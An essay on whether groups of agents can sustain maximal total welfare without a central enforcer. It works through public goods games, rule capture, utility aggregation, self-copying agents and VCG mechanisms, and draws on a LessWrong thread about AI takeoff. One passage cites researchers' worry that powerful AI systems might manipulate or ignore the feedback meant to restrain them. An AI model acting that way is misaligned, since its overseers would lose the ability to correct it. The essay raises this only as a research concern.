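# Can a society of agents keep maximising total welfare without a central enforcer?

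## The question and the ideas it rests on

Game theory and economics have long studied how a group of agents can do well when each looks after itself. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions according to what it wants, such as a person, a firm or a trading program. A common measure of how well the group does is its aggregate welfare, or "the total", which adds up how far each member gets what it wants. Groups often end up well below the highest total possible, and the textbook remedy is an authority, usually a state, that can make members comply. Whether a group can reach the highest total and stay there without such an authority is much less settled.

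A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, raised this question under "We're already in AI takeoff", a post published on 8 March 2022 by Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. Valentine claimed that ideologies and institutions already behave like unfriendly superintelligences running on human minds, and that making AI safe is fundamentally a coordination problem. One participant in the thread doubted that lessons from human coalitions would apply to machines, because humans have roughly the same desires and the same kind of mind, and so find one another fairly easy to understand. Another reason for doubt was that selection for offspring produced creatures that are competent at many things but do not particularly try to maximise their offspring.

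The commenter answered that, as far as they knew, nobody had solved the problem for any coalition, human or theoretical. A solution, for them, would be a system of interacting agents that maximises the satisfaction of desires across all its members and keeps doing so by itself. Economies meant to maximise total welfare don't stay that way, because their more powerful members take control or change the market rules in their own favour, by lobbying, cheating, ignoring the rules and weakening enforcement. The commenter also recalled reading that corruption-resistant systems have had little research. This somewhat understates the existing work, since economists, computer scientists and biologists have all studied parts of the problem, mostly under other names.

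One could suppose a benevolent agent strong enough to hold everyone to the goal, such as a superintelligent AI with the right values. The commenter called this "cheating" unless one can also describe how that agent works and how it maintains itself and its goal. The demand is fair, because supposing such an agent only moves the maintenance problem from the society into the agent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which examines how long an institution run by advanced AI could keep its aims, partly meets this demand. Digital error correction would make random errors in the stored values extremely unlikely, even over millions or billions of years, and copies in many places would survive any local accident. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action could then destroy all the copies. So preventing accidental drift looks easier than dealing with members who want the goal changed, or ensuring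 that the agent had the right goal to begin with.

The commenter hoped that an answer without such an agent might help with aligning AI or stop people from creating a misaligned one. The other participant doubted this, arguing that an intelligence explosion (a runaway burst of AI self-improvement) or its lead-up makes power local. Even if that is right, the question about societies remains, and we can state it precisely using a very small society.

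### Four agents and a common pot

Four agents hold 10 units each. Each decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to put its 10 units into a common pot or keep them. The pot is then multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all four, regardless of who contributed.

This is a game in the technical sense, which means it specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and the utility each player gets from every combination of strategies. A utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies one agent's desires. Here one unit is worth one point of utility to everybody, so the total is a simple sum.

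If *k* agents contribute, each of the four receives 4*k* units from the pot. A contributor ends with 4*k* units, an agent who kept its units ends with 10 + 4*k*, and the four together have 40 + 6*k*.

| Agents who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each of the others ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

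If one agent contributes its 10 units, they become 16 in the pot. The agent gets 4 back, and its three neighbours get the other 12. Contributing therefore leaves the agent 6 units worse off but raises the total by 6. These amounts don't depend on what the others do, so keeping the units is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for the agent whatever the others choose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. This game has one, the top row, where all four agents keep their units and get 10 each. The bottom row is better for every agent, but it is not an equilibrium, because any agent can raise its own payoff from 16 to 22 by switching alone, which leaves the other three with 12 each. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by an act that lowers the total, is a social dilemma. The game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier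 is between 1 and the number of agents, which here is 4. Below 1, contributing would lower the total, so nobody should do it. Above 4, a contributor would get back more than it put in, so self-interest would lead every agent to contribute.

The equilibrium describes the agents' incentives. It does not guarantee that the outcome is good, as the top row shows, or that the agents will find it. Finding it is easy in this game but a serious obstacle in larger ones. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for general two-player games. This makes dominant strategies valuable, because an agent that has one does not need to work out what the others will do, or what they think it will do.

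### What it takes for the maximum to last

If the four agents reach 64, "keeps maximising the total" can mean several things, and a rule that achieves one may not help achieve another.

The weakest reading, called the incentive test here, is that no member gains by deviating under the present rules. Without a fine, the game fails this test because an agent always gains 6 units by keeping its 10. Suppose instead that any agent that keeps its 10 units pays a fine of 7, which the other members share equally. A lone holdout then ends with 15 units, when it would have had 16 by contributing. The fine exceeds the gain from keeping in every row of the table, so contributing becomes the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is full contribution, with a total of 64.

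A society passes the recovery test if it returns to the maximum total welfare after a shock, such as a mistake, a lost message or a bout of panic. With the fine in place, the society passes, because even after a round in which nobody contributes, each agent's best move in the next round is to contribute. The total returns to 64 as soon as the agents do so.

An agreement without fines can pass the incentive test but fail the recovery test. Suppose the four agents play repeatedly, and each contributes as long as everyone always has, but keeps its units forever after the first lapse. If the agents care enough about later rounds, nobody gains by lapsing, because an agent that lapses gets 22 once and then 10 instead of 16 in every later round. But if one agent lapses by accident, the total is 58 in that round and 40 in every later round, even though each agent acts sensibly throughout, because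 nothing in the agreement restores contributions.

Neither test addresses the commenter's complaint. That requires a rule-change test, which checks whether the rules survive attempts to change them. In the earlier example with a fine of 7, suppose one agent wins an exemption. The other three still contribute, because each gets 12 by contributing and would get 11 by withholding. The exempt agent withholds and gets 22. The total falls from 64 to 58, even though everyone is following the current rules.

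The exemption is worth 6 units a round to its holder, who would gain by lobbying for it as long as the lobbying used up less than that. The three losers lose 12 units between them, but only 4 each. Suppose any one of them could block the exemption by giving up 5 units a round. Blocking would raise the total from 58 to 59 but leave the blocker 1 unit worse off than if it had accepted the loss. Defending the rules is therefore itself a social dilemma, nested inside the one the rules were supposed to solve. The three could share the 5 units, but then each would have a reason to leave its part to the other two.

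Nor does the attempt have to come from one agent. If two win exemptions together, they end with 18 each, still above 16, while the two who go on paying get 8 and the total drops to 52. That is collusion, joint action by some members that benefits them and lowers the total, and its result is capture, the takeover of the rules by members who bend them to their own advantage. (Three exempt agents would end with 14 each and would regret it. The fourth could not fill the pot alone.)

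A society can pass the incentive test and the recovery test perfectly and still decay in the way the commenter described, because both tests are designed for fixed rules, and in real economies some members can rewrite the rules.

A further question for each test is whether it still holds when members join, leave or change. In the pot example with *n* members, a contribution of 10 brings 16/*n* back to the contributor, so withholding it gains 10 − 16/*n*. For four members that gain is 6. For five it is 6.8, so the fine of 7 still works and the total is 80. For six it is about 7.3, so every member does better by keeping its units and paying the fine. The pot stays empty, the fines cancel out as the members pay them to one another, and all six agents end with 10 each. Adding the sixth member therefore lowers the total from 80 to 60 under the same rules, because the fine was set for a smaller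 group.

Members who stay can also change. One may grow so rich or strong that a fine no longer deters it. Its desires may also change, possibly because other members change them. Another reader in the same LessWrong thread complained that firms have moved from making the best product to making customers want a worse one. If welfare is measured by satisfied desires, it is far from obvious how to score that.

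### Two senses of "super-agent"

A fine deters only if somebody can collect it, and the obvious candidate is a strong enforcer. The commenter ruled out a super-agent, so we need to define exactly how strong an enforcer can be before it counts as one. A super-agent is one agent, or one body acting as a single agent, that can impose or change the society's rules even if all the others resist.

A super-agent must be able to overpower all the other agents together. The strongest of the four agents is not a super-agent if the other three can stop it by joining forces. Nor is a collector of fines whom the members can dismiss. Such a collector is a guardian, an agent who enforces the rules but could also break them, and this raises the old problem of who guards the guardians. A bloc of three that always acts as one and can force its will on the fourth is a super-agent, but a majority that forms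 afresh on every issue is not, because there is no single body behind it. The condition "no super-agent" therefore permits any number of enforcers, provided that none of them can override the rest.

The same distinction separates two pictures of AI's future, which Millidge calls AI monotheism and AI polytheism in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025). In the monotheist picture, one system improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent, and a system that far ahead could well be a super-agent in the sense just given. The commenter's question concerns the polytheist picture, in which many AIs compete.

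The word "agent" can also describe a society as a whole. Confusing the two uses makes the question seem contradictory, because a society that reliably maximises something already sounds like one big agent. Chang and colleagues use the word in this second way when they write that a society of simple agents "can be abstracted as a super-agent", meaning that it can be described as one. In their example, a corporation pursues profit as if it were a single rational agent, although it consists of people who each solve their own problems, most of them unaware that many of their colleagues exist.

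In Chang and colleagues' model, agents bid at each moment in an auction for the right to act on the current state of the world. The winner changes that state and in effect sells the result to the winner of the next auction. An agent's local objective is its profit from these trades, which is the reward it collects plus the next winner's bid, minus the price it paid. The society's global objective is the sum of all rewards from the environment over time, with later rewards counting for less. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the value to the society of its acting now, provided the society chooses well afterwards. When all agents bid this way, the society makes the same decisions as an ideal single decision-maker would, without any agent giving orders to another.

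A society can therefore be a super-agent in the descriptive sense without containing one in the sense of an overpowering enforcer. This is more or less what the commenter asked for, and the proof shows that the idea is coherent. But the proof covers only part of the question. An equilibrium meets the incentive test, but the rule-change test cannot arise in the model, because an agent there consists only of a way of bidding and a way of transforming the state, and neither can alter the auction. The auction stays as the researchers designed it. In the four-agent game, the corresponding assumption would be that nobody can ask for an exemption.

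Such a society also maximises something different from what the commenter wanted. The global objective in the model is reward from the environment, which need not equal the sum of the members' own utilities. Similarly, the corporation may coordinate its staff very well in pursuit of profit and leave many of them miserable, and an observer could still correctly describe it as one well-organised agent.

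## What the total is, and how it shifts when the members change

In the pot example, one unit was worth one point of utility to everybody, so working out the total meant counting units. In general, each member *i* of a society attaches a utility *u*ᵢ(*x*) to every possible outcome *x*, and the total for *n* members is

*W*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*).

Maximising the total means bringing about the outcome with the highest *W*. The formula works only if the utilities are measured in the same unit and stay the same, and *n* is fixed. Any of these conditions can fail, and then what a society maximises can change even though it still follows the same rule.

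### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for treating total welfare as a sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He began his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that the older, intuitive version of this idea had not withstood criticism. He rebuilt it from choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities.

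John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to use such choices to measure desires. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 16 units for certain and an even chance of 4 or 36. The utility of 16 units must then be halfway between the utilities of 4 and 36. If 4 units have a utility of 2 and 36 units a utility of 6, then 16 units have a utility of 4. For these three amounts, the utility is the square root of the number of units. Any agent whose choices between lotteries are consistent enough has a scale like this and chooses as if it were maximising its expected utility. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

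The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. It concerns a fixed population and has three premises:

1. Each member's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which orders lotteries as better or worse for the society, obeys them too.
3. If every member finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, then A is at least as good overall. If some member also finds A strictly better, A is strictly better overall. (This is a Pareto condition, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

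It follows that a weighted sum of the members' utilities gives the overall ranking. By the third premise, two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility rank equally overall, so the overall value depends only on the list of those expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries offer, and by the second premise the overall value is the average of the two lotteries' overall values. A function that always turns averages into averages in this way is linear, so it multiplies each member's utility by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

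The weights are the weak point. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain that if the third premise covered only cases where all members are indifferent, a weight could be zero or negative, and making somebody happier might then lower the total. The stronger premise rules this out. Even so, the weights may not be unique unless each member has a preference between some pair of lotteries that leaves everyone else indifferent. The weights may also depend on the utilities they multiply. To get equal weights, d'Aspremont and Mongin add an anonymity condition, under which swapping the members' utilities makes no difference. Members could vote on the weights instead, but they would need a rule for that vote, and a voting rule used to choose among voting rules may not select itself.

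The premises have critics too. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann 1 point of utility on heads and Ben 1 point on tails, while another gives both of them 1 point on heads and neither anything on tails. Ann and Ben each have an even chance of 1 point in either toss, so both are indifferent, and the third premise therefore makes the tosses equally good. Somebody who values equality for its own sake will prefer the second, and Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the premise. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, defends the theorem by arguing that our intuitions about distributing good things are a poor guide to distributing utility. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.) The difference between goods and utility explains much of the ordinary preference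 for sharing, because an extra unit of a good usually does more for somebody who has little. But it doesn't answer the coin-toss objection, because those payoffs are already in utility.

### Finding a common unit

Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, begins with someone deciding which friend should get a spare concert ticket. The owner tries to judge who would enjoy the concert most, which means comparing how much each friend would gain. Comparing gains is enough to maximise total welfare, but a rule that favours the worst-off member requires comparing how happy the friends are to begin with.

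Harsanyi thought that we can compare different people's welfare because the differences between people have causes. If we knew the psychological laws that turn a person's genes, education and experience into tastes, we could work out how much satisfaction anyone would get from anything. Our estimates of those laws are poor, so we make mistakes, but mistaken comparisons can still be meaningful. He allowed that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves.

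This is a reasonable defence for a society of people, but it is much weaker for one that also includes firms and trading programs, since we have no reason to expect one set of psychological laws to cover them all. Somebody would then have to choose how to weigh their utilities against one another.

Even for one person, the scale is disputed. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that choices between lotteries yield a number, but that nothing shows this number measures the person's well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. Her reply concerns each person's scale separately, and she accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum for comparisons between people.

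### Sum, minimum and product

The choice of exchange rate can decide who gets everything. In Endriss and Maudet's *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, Bob and Mary divide a bottle of wine and an empty glass. Bob values the glass at 3, the wine at 12 and the pair at 15. Mary values them at 5, 7 and 17. Two common alternatives to the sum are the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off member, and the Nash product, which multiplies the members' utilities. *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering*, also by Endriss and Maudet, notes that the product rises both when overall utility grows and when a redistribution reduces inequality.

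| Allocation | Bob | Mary | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has both | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob has the wine, Mary the glass | 12 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 60 |
| Bob has the glass, Mary the wine | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Mary has both | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 17 whether Bob gets the wine and Mary the glass or Mary gets both and Bob nothing. The minimum and the product both favour giving Bob the wine and Mary the glass. (This is not the most equal allocation. The gap between the two is 7, against 4 if they swap.)

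If we double all of Mary's numbers, her choices stay the same, including those between lotteries, but the sum is now highest when she has both items, at 34. If we instead divide her original numbers by ten, the sum is highest when Bob has both, and the minimum is highest when Mary has the wine. The same allocation has the highest product throughout, because rescaling one member's utilities multiplies every product by the same factor. Using the product therefore requires a zero point for each member but no exchange rate between them.

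The natural zero point is what a member would get by leaving. If leaving means getting nothing, maximising the sum may give Bob no reason to stay, while maximising the minimum or the product gives both members a reason. But suppose Bob owns the glass and Mary the wine, and each can leave with what they own. Mary then has 7 and won't accept a swap that leaves her with 5, even though it would raise the sum from 10 to 17. No other allocation in the table is acceptable to both, so without some further arrangement they stay at 10.

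A side payment would solve this. If money is worth the same to both, Bob could swap and pay Mary 5.5, leaving him with 6.5 and her with 10.5. Each would be 3.5 better off than by leaving, and the total would be 17. This division also maximises the product of their gains over leaving, the quantity John Nash used in his theory of bargaining. A lottery between the two allocations worth 17 could give them the same expected utilities as the side payment, but after the draw either Bob would have nothing or Mary would have only the glass, and the loser would have done better by leaving.

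Of the measures compared here, the product of gains over leaving therefore gives members the least reason to leave. It keeps everyone in whenever some available outcome is better than leaving for every member, and unlike the minimum, it does not depend on an exchange rate. Its drawback is that each member's share depends on what they could get by leaving. If Mary could get 9 elsewhere instead of 7, her share would rise to 11.5 and Bob's would fall to 5.5, even though the wine and the glass were the same.

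### Desires that change, or that somebody changes

Endriss and Maudet assume that utilities stay constant during a negotiation, and admit that this may be unrealistic over an agent's whole life. A society that keeps maximising its total has to last much longer than one negotiation.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives one account of why desires drift. In its model, people act as if they were asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, and they answer from memory. The usual theory instead has them start from a utility and choose what maximises it. Somebody who remembers many happy hours of sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music, and few of electronic dance music, concludes that they are the kind of person who prefers the folk music. Their preference is thus a product of their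 behaviour and exposure. Advertisers rely on the same effect when they place products in films.

This gives members a way to raise the total without serving anybody better. Suppose a customer would get 10 points from a good tool and 1 point from a poor one. Making the good tool takes 8 points off the total, and making the poor one takes off 1. A campaign that takes off 1 more point can make the customer want the poor tool as much as they used to want the good one. If we count the customer's original desires, the good tool adds 2 to the total, while the campaign and the poor tool together subtract 1. But the campaign and the poor tool add 8 if we count the desires the customer ends up with. A society that counts current desires will therefore favour the campaign. This differs from a member misreporting its desires, because the customer sincerely wants the poor tool and the true total has changed.

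Counting only the original desires would block the campaign, but it would also ignore everything people come to value through education or experience. Another option is to count the desires people would have without outside influence, but these are hard to identify. Leibo and colleagues attribute the vast majority of behaviour to social causes, and if they are right, there may be little left once that influence is removed. Their case rests mainly on simplicity, since they accept that reward-based theories can explain the same facts. But even if influence is much weaker than they think, the problem arises as long as one member profits from changing what another wants.

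A more modest test is whether the customer would have agreed to the change if asked beforehand. Most people would refuse the campaign but might well accept lessons in appreciating music. The test fails for children and newly built agents because they have no settled earlier desires.

### Members who copy themselves

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. Harsanyi pointed out that maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare are equivalent only while the number of individuals is constant. That number changes when agents copy themselves.

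Suppose four agents share 64 units equally, and each agent's utility is the square root of its units, as in the lottery example. One agent then makes twelve copies of itself, and the society divides the same 64 units equally among all sixteen.

| | Members | Units each | Utility each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| After copying | 16 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 2 |

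Copying doubles total welfare and halves the average. The three agents that did not copy themselves each drop from 4 points to 2, and the copier and its copies now hold 52 of the 64 units. An agent that cares only about its own share loses by copying, but one that cares equally about all its copies gains, because the combined welfare of the copier and its copies rises from 4 points to 26.

With *n* members sharing equally, the total is 8√*n* and the average is 8/√*n*. In this example, adding members always raises the total, so it has no maximum, even though each member's utility falls towards zero. Philosophers call a conclusion of this kind the repugnant conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it but, oddly, can mean turning away a newcomer whose arrival would harm nobody. If a newcomer joins the original four with 9 units for its own use, it has a utility of 3 and the others keep theirs.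 The total rises from 16 to 19, but the average falls from 4 to 3.8.

The society could instead give each founding member 16 units, to be shared with any copies it makes. The three other founders would then keep their 4 points each and have no new reason to leave. The copier and its copies would have about 1.1 points each, and the total would be about 26.4, which is 5.6 less than under equal division. Protecting the existing members therefore lowers the total if the copies count fully. The copies are real members with desires of their own, unlike the false identities of one actor posing as many.

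### Members who disagree about the facts

So far the members have agreed about what their actions will lead to. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a case where they disagree. Two players with different utilities and beliefs build a machine to act for both of them, and each knows what the other believes. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, with each player judging by their own beliefs.

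Critch proves that every such policy maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, each calculated with that player's own beliefs. The starting weights can vary, and one player can even have all the weight. After making observations, the machine must multiply each player's starting weight by the probability that player had assigned to those observations, so weight shifts towards the player who predicted them better. If the players share the same beliefs, the ratio of the weights stays the same and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

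In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving one person the whole cake maximises the weighted sum once that person has more than two thirds of the weight, so Alice gets it all. If the robot sees green, Bob gets it all. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. A machine whose weights stay constant after its observations cannot give both of them an expected 27. Depending on the weights, it will split the cake or favour one person, whichever colour it sees, and Critch shows that breaking ties by colour does not help.

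Maximising a constant weighted sum is therefore not Pareto optimal for members who disagree about the facts. But the policy both players prefer lowers the total they actually receive. Splitting the cake produces 20 + 20 = 40 points, while the bet produces 30 + 0 = 30, whatever the colour, so they give up 10 points by agreeing to it. Alice's and Bob's expected points from the bet add up to 54, but together they are certain to get only 30.

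According to Greaves, Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont have argued that a society should defer to people's tastes but need not defer to their beliefs about facts. The cake example supports this view. A society could settle on one set of beliefs, keep the weights constant and split the cake. But it would then have to prevent Alice and Bob from making a bet they both want, and without a central enforcer they might make it in private.

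The shifting weights also put the agreement at risk. If the robot makes three independent observations of this kind and sees red each time, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's. Bob accepted that possibility beforehand, when he thought it very unlikely, but now he has almost no influence over the robot and good reason to abandon it. Critch's theorem covers which policy the players should choose, but not what would hold them to it afterwards.

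### Doing without a shared objective

Leibo and several of the same colleagues doubt that a society should have a total to maximise. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information would end up agreeing about values. They treat coherent extrapolated volition as a leading example of that idea. They picture a society as a patchwork of communities that may disagree forever, held together by conventions and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and habits of compromise. People comply for many reasons. For example, someone may accept an unwelcome ruling because the court seems legitimate, because the state would enforce it, or because things have always worked that way.

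In the earlier paper on appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues see no reason to search for "the one true collective objective", and would rather maintain the means of resolving conflict. They suspect that pursuing a common goal will often mean one group imposing its values on the rest. Every shared decision has losers, and a society needs to keep them engaged. The example of the wine and the glass supports their view, since whoever sets the exchange rate between Bob's utility and Mary's also decides who gets what.

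Bob and Mary can want different things forever and still use total welfare to rank the compromises between them. They need to agree on how to weight each person's welfare, which is hard, but much easier than agreeing on values.

The absence of conflict also doesn't show that a convention is good. In the pot game, the four agents could customarily keep their units. Nobody would quarrel or break the rule, but each would get 10 when each could get 16. Leibo and colleagues concede that conventions can do harm. They mention slavery, which many societies once considered appropriate, and research showing that women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. We can see the failure in the pot game without comparing the agents' utilities, because every agent would gain from a change. But slaveholders lost something when slavery was abolished. To say that a society was better off without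 it, we have to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, which requires at least a rough aggregate.

Total welfare can serve as a standard for judging conventions even if no one has the power to impose it. Someone must still check that the conventions meet that standard. Leibo and colleagues raise the possibility that powerful AI systems will manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to restrain them. They call for decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when systems try to do this, but they do not describe how one would work.

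## Payments that align each agent with the total

One kind of feedback that economists have worked out in detail is paying each agent for the effect of its choice on everyone else. In the pot game, an agent that contributes a unit loses 0.6 overall, and the other three agents gain 1.2 in total. Paying the agent 1.2 for that unit turns its loss into a gain of 0.6, which equals the group's total gain from the contribution.

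The three agents who benefit can fund the payment by each giving the contributor 0.4 per unit, which is what the unit brings them. An agent that contributes its 10 units then ends with 16, and one that keeps them ends with 10, whatever the others do. The payments cancel out across the group, and full contribution gives a total of 64. Two agents who agree to keep their units lower only their own payoffs. The fine of 7 stopped working when a sixth member joined, but these payments work for a group of any size because a contributor always ends up with all 16 units its 10 produce.

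Balanced payments can also solve harder contribution problems. *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games* considers a group whose members put effort into a shared project until they complete it, and derives payments between members that lead each one to work as hard as is best for the group.

The payments in the pot game depend on everyone knowing what a unit in the pot is worth to each agent, but usually only the agent itself knows what an outcome is worth to it. If neighbours paid according to what they said a contribution was worth to them, each could avoid paying by saying it was worth nothing.

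### Charging for harm to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, deals with private values. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the mechanism chooses the outcome *a* with the highest reported total. It then charges agent *i* the amount

*t*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(*v*₋ᵢ) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*a*),

where the sum runs over every agent *j* except *i*. This is the form that Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008), in *Distributed Multiagent Resource Allocation in Diminishing Marginal Return Domains*, give. Here *v*ⱼ(*a*) is the value that agent *j* reports for the chosen outcome, *v*₋ᵢ stands for all the reports except agent *i*'s, and *h*ᵢ can be any function of those reports.

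Telling the truth is a dominant strategy for each agent. Agent *i* ends up with its true value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values, minus *h*ᵢ, which it cannot influence. It therefore wants the outcome that maximises its true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of all reported values, so agent *i* gets the outcome it wants by reporting truthfully. This holds whatever the others report.

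A common choice for *h*ᵢ is the highest total the other agents could have reached without agent *i*. Agent *i* then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total.

Suppose three agents have to choose between two projects. Agent 1 values project X at 50, while agents 2 and 3 value project Y at 30 and 10. If everyone is honest, X wins by 50 to 40. Without agent 1, the others would have got 40 units of value from Y, so agent 1 pays 40 and keeps a net gain of 10. It cannot do better by lying, because any claim above 40 leads to the same payment and any claim below 40 loses the project. If X were worth only 35 to it, a claim of 50 would win the project but leave it 5 units worse off.

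This protection covers one agent at a time. The table shows what happens when agents 2 and 3 exaggerate.

| Claims of agents 2 and 3 for Y | Project chosen | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 (honest) | X | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 and 10 | Y | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 and 60 | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If agent 2 exaggerates alone, it pays 40 for a project worth 30 to it. If both supporters of Y claim 60, Y would still win if either one were absent, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays. They gain 30 and 10, agent 1 loses, and the true total falls from 50 to 40.

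The two colluders don't need to trust each other. Once agent 2 claims 60, agent 3 pays nothing whatever it says, so it has no reason to back out. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for each agent, but only in the sense that no other report does better. The lie does equally well when the other agent lies too, so the pair of lies is a Nash equilibrium. A single agent that wanted Y could get the same result by posing as two.

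### Where the money goes

Agent 1's payment of 40 units has to leave the group. If agents 2 and 3 shared it equally, agent 2 could gain by claiming 39 for Y instead of 30. X would still win, by 50 to 49, but agent 1 would pay 49 and agent 2's share would rise from 20 to 24.5. Sending the money away removes this temptation, but it leaves the three agents with 50 − 40 = 10 units of benefit between them. Although VCG picks the better project, the agents would have been better off as a group choosing Y without any payments, which would have given them 40 units.

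Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that if the agents' values are unrestricted, no choice of *h* makes the payments balance for every possible set of reports. Under the same condition, any mechanism that makes honesty dominant and always selects the outcome with the highest total must use payments of the VCG form.

A case with two agents shows why. They must decide whether to build a bridge from which each would either gain 1 or lose 1. The highest possible total is 2 if both would gain, and 0 otherwise. The two agents' charges add up to *h*₁ + *h*₂ minus this total, where *h*₁ depends only on agent 2's report and *h*₂ only on agent 1's. For the charges to balance every time, *h*₁ + *h*₂ must equal 2 when both would gain and 0 in the other three cases.

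Add the case where both gain to the case where both lose, and we get

*h*₁(gain) + *h*₂(gain) + *h*₁(loss) + *h*₂(loss) = 2.

When we add the two cases where one agent gains and the other loses, the same four numbers must sum to 0. So no choice of *h* works.

*A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) recounts how Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, balanced the budget by weakening the honesty requirement. In their mechanism, honesty need only be best for each agent when the others are honest too. Each agent receives the average effect of its report on the others, calculated over everything they might report. This amount depends only on the agent's own report, so the others can fund it without changing what they themselves want to report. The method requires the agents' private information to be independent and a shared, accurate view of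 how likely each report is.

### When members can refuse

Payments can balance across a group and still leave one member worse off than if it had stayed out. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the smallest case of this, with one seller, one buyer and one object. The two valuations are independent, and each trader knows only its own. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, list the four properties that, by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, no mechanism can have together:

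- efficiency, so that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does;
- budget balance, so that the traders need no outside money;
- voluntary participation, so that neither trader, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose by taking part;
- truthfulness, so that each trader does best by being honest if the other is.

The theorem, as restated in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026), applies when gains from trade are uncertain. If everyone knew that the buyer's valuation was above 8 and the seller's below 4, the two could always trade at 6.

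Suppose instead that each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. The buyer is tempted to understate their valuation and the seller to overstate theirs. VCG removes both temptations by charging the buyer the seller's valuation and paying the seller the buyer's valuation. Each trader then receives the whole gain from the trade, so an outsider has to provide a subsidy equal to that gain. The subsidy averages 2 units, and in this case no smaller one would work.

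Without a subsidy, the traders could agree beforehand on a price of 6 and trade only if both want to. This keeps the last three properties and captures 1.5 of the 2 units. The best rule that the theorem allows lets them trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least 3 higher than the seller's, and captures about 1.7. More generally, McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim show that the impossibility returns once the traders have several units or several kinds of goods to exchange, even if efficiency only has to cover trades acceptable to both at the given prices.

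So two traders can get fairly close to the maximum, but they cannot guarantee reaching it. An authority that could force both of them to take part could achieve the other three properties. A society without a super-agent has no such authority, so voluntary participation is the property it can least do without. The traders could also commit before learning their own valuations, when both expect to gain, but something would then have to hold them to the agreement once one of them learns that it will lose.

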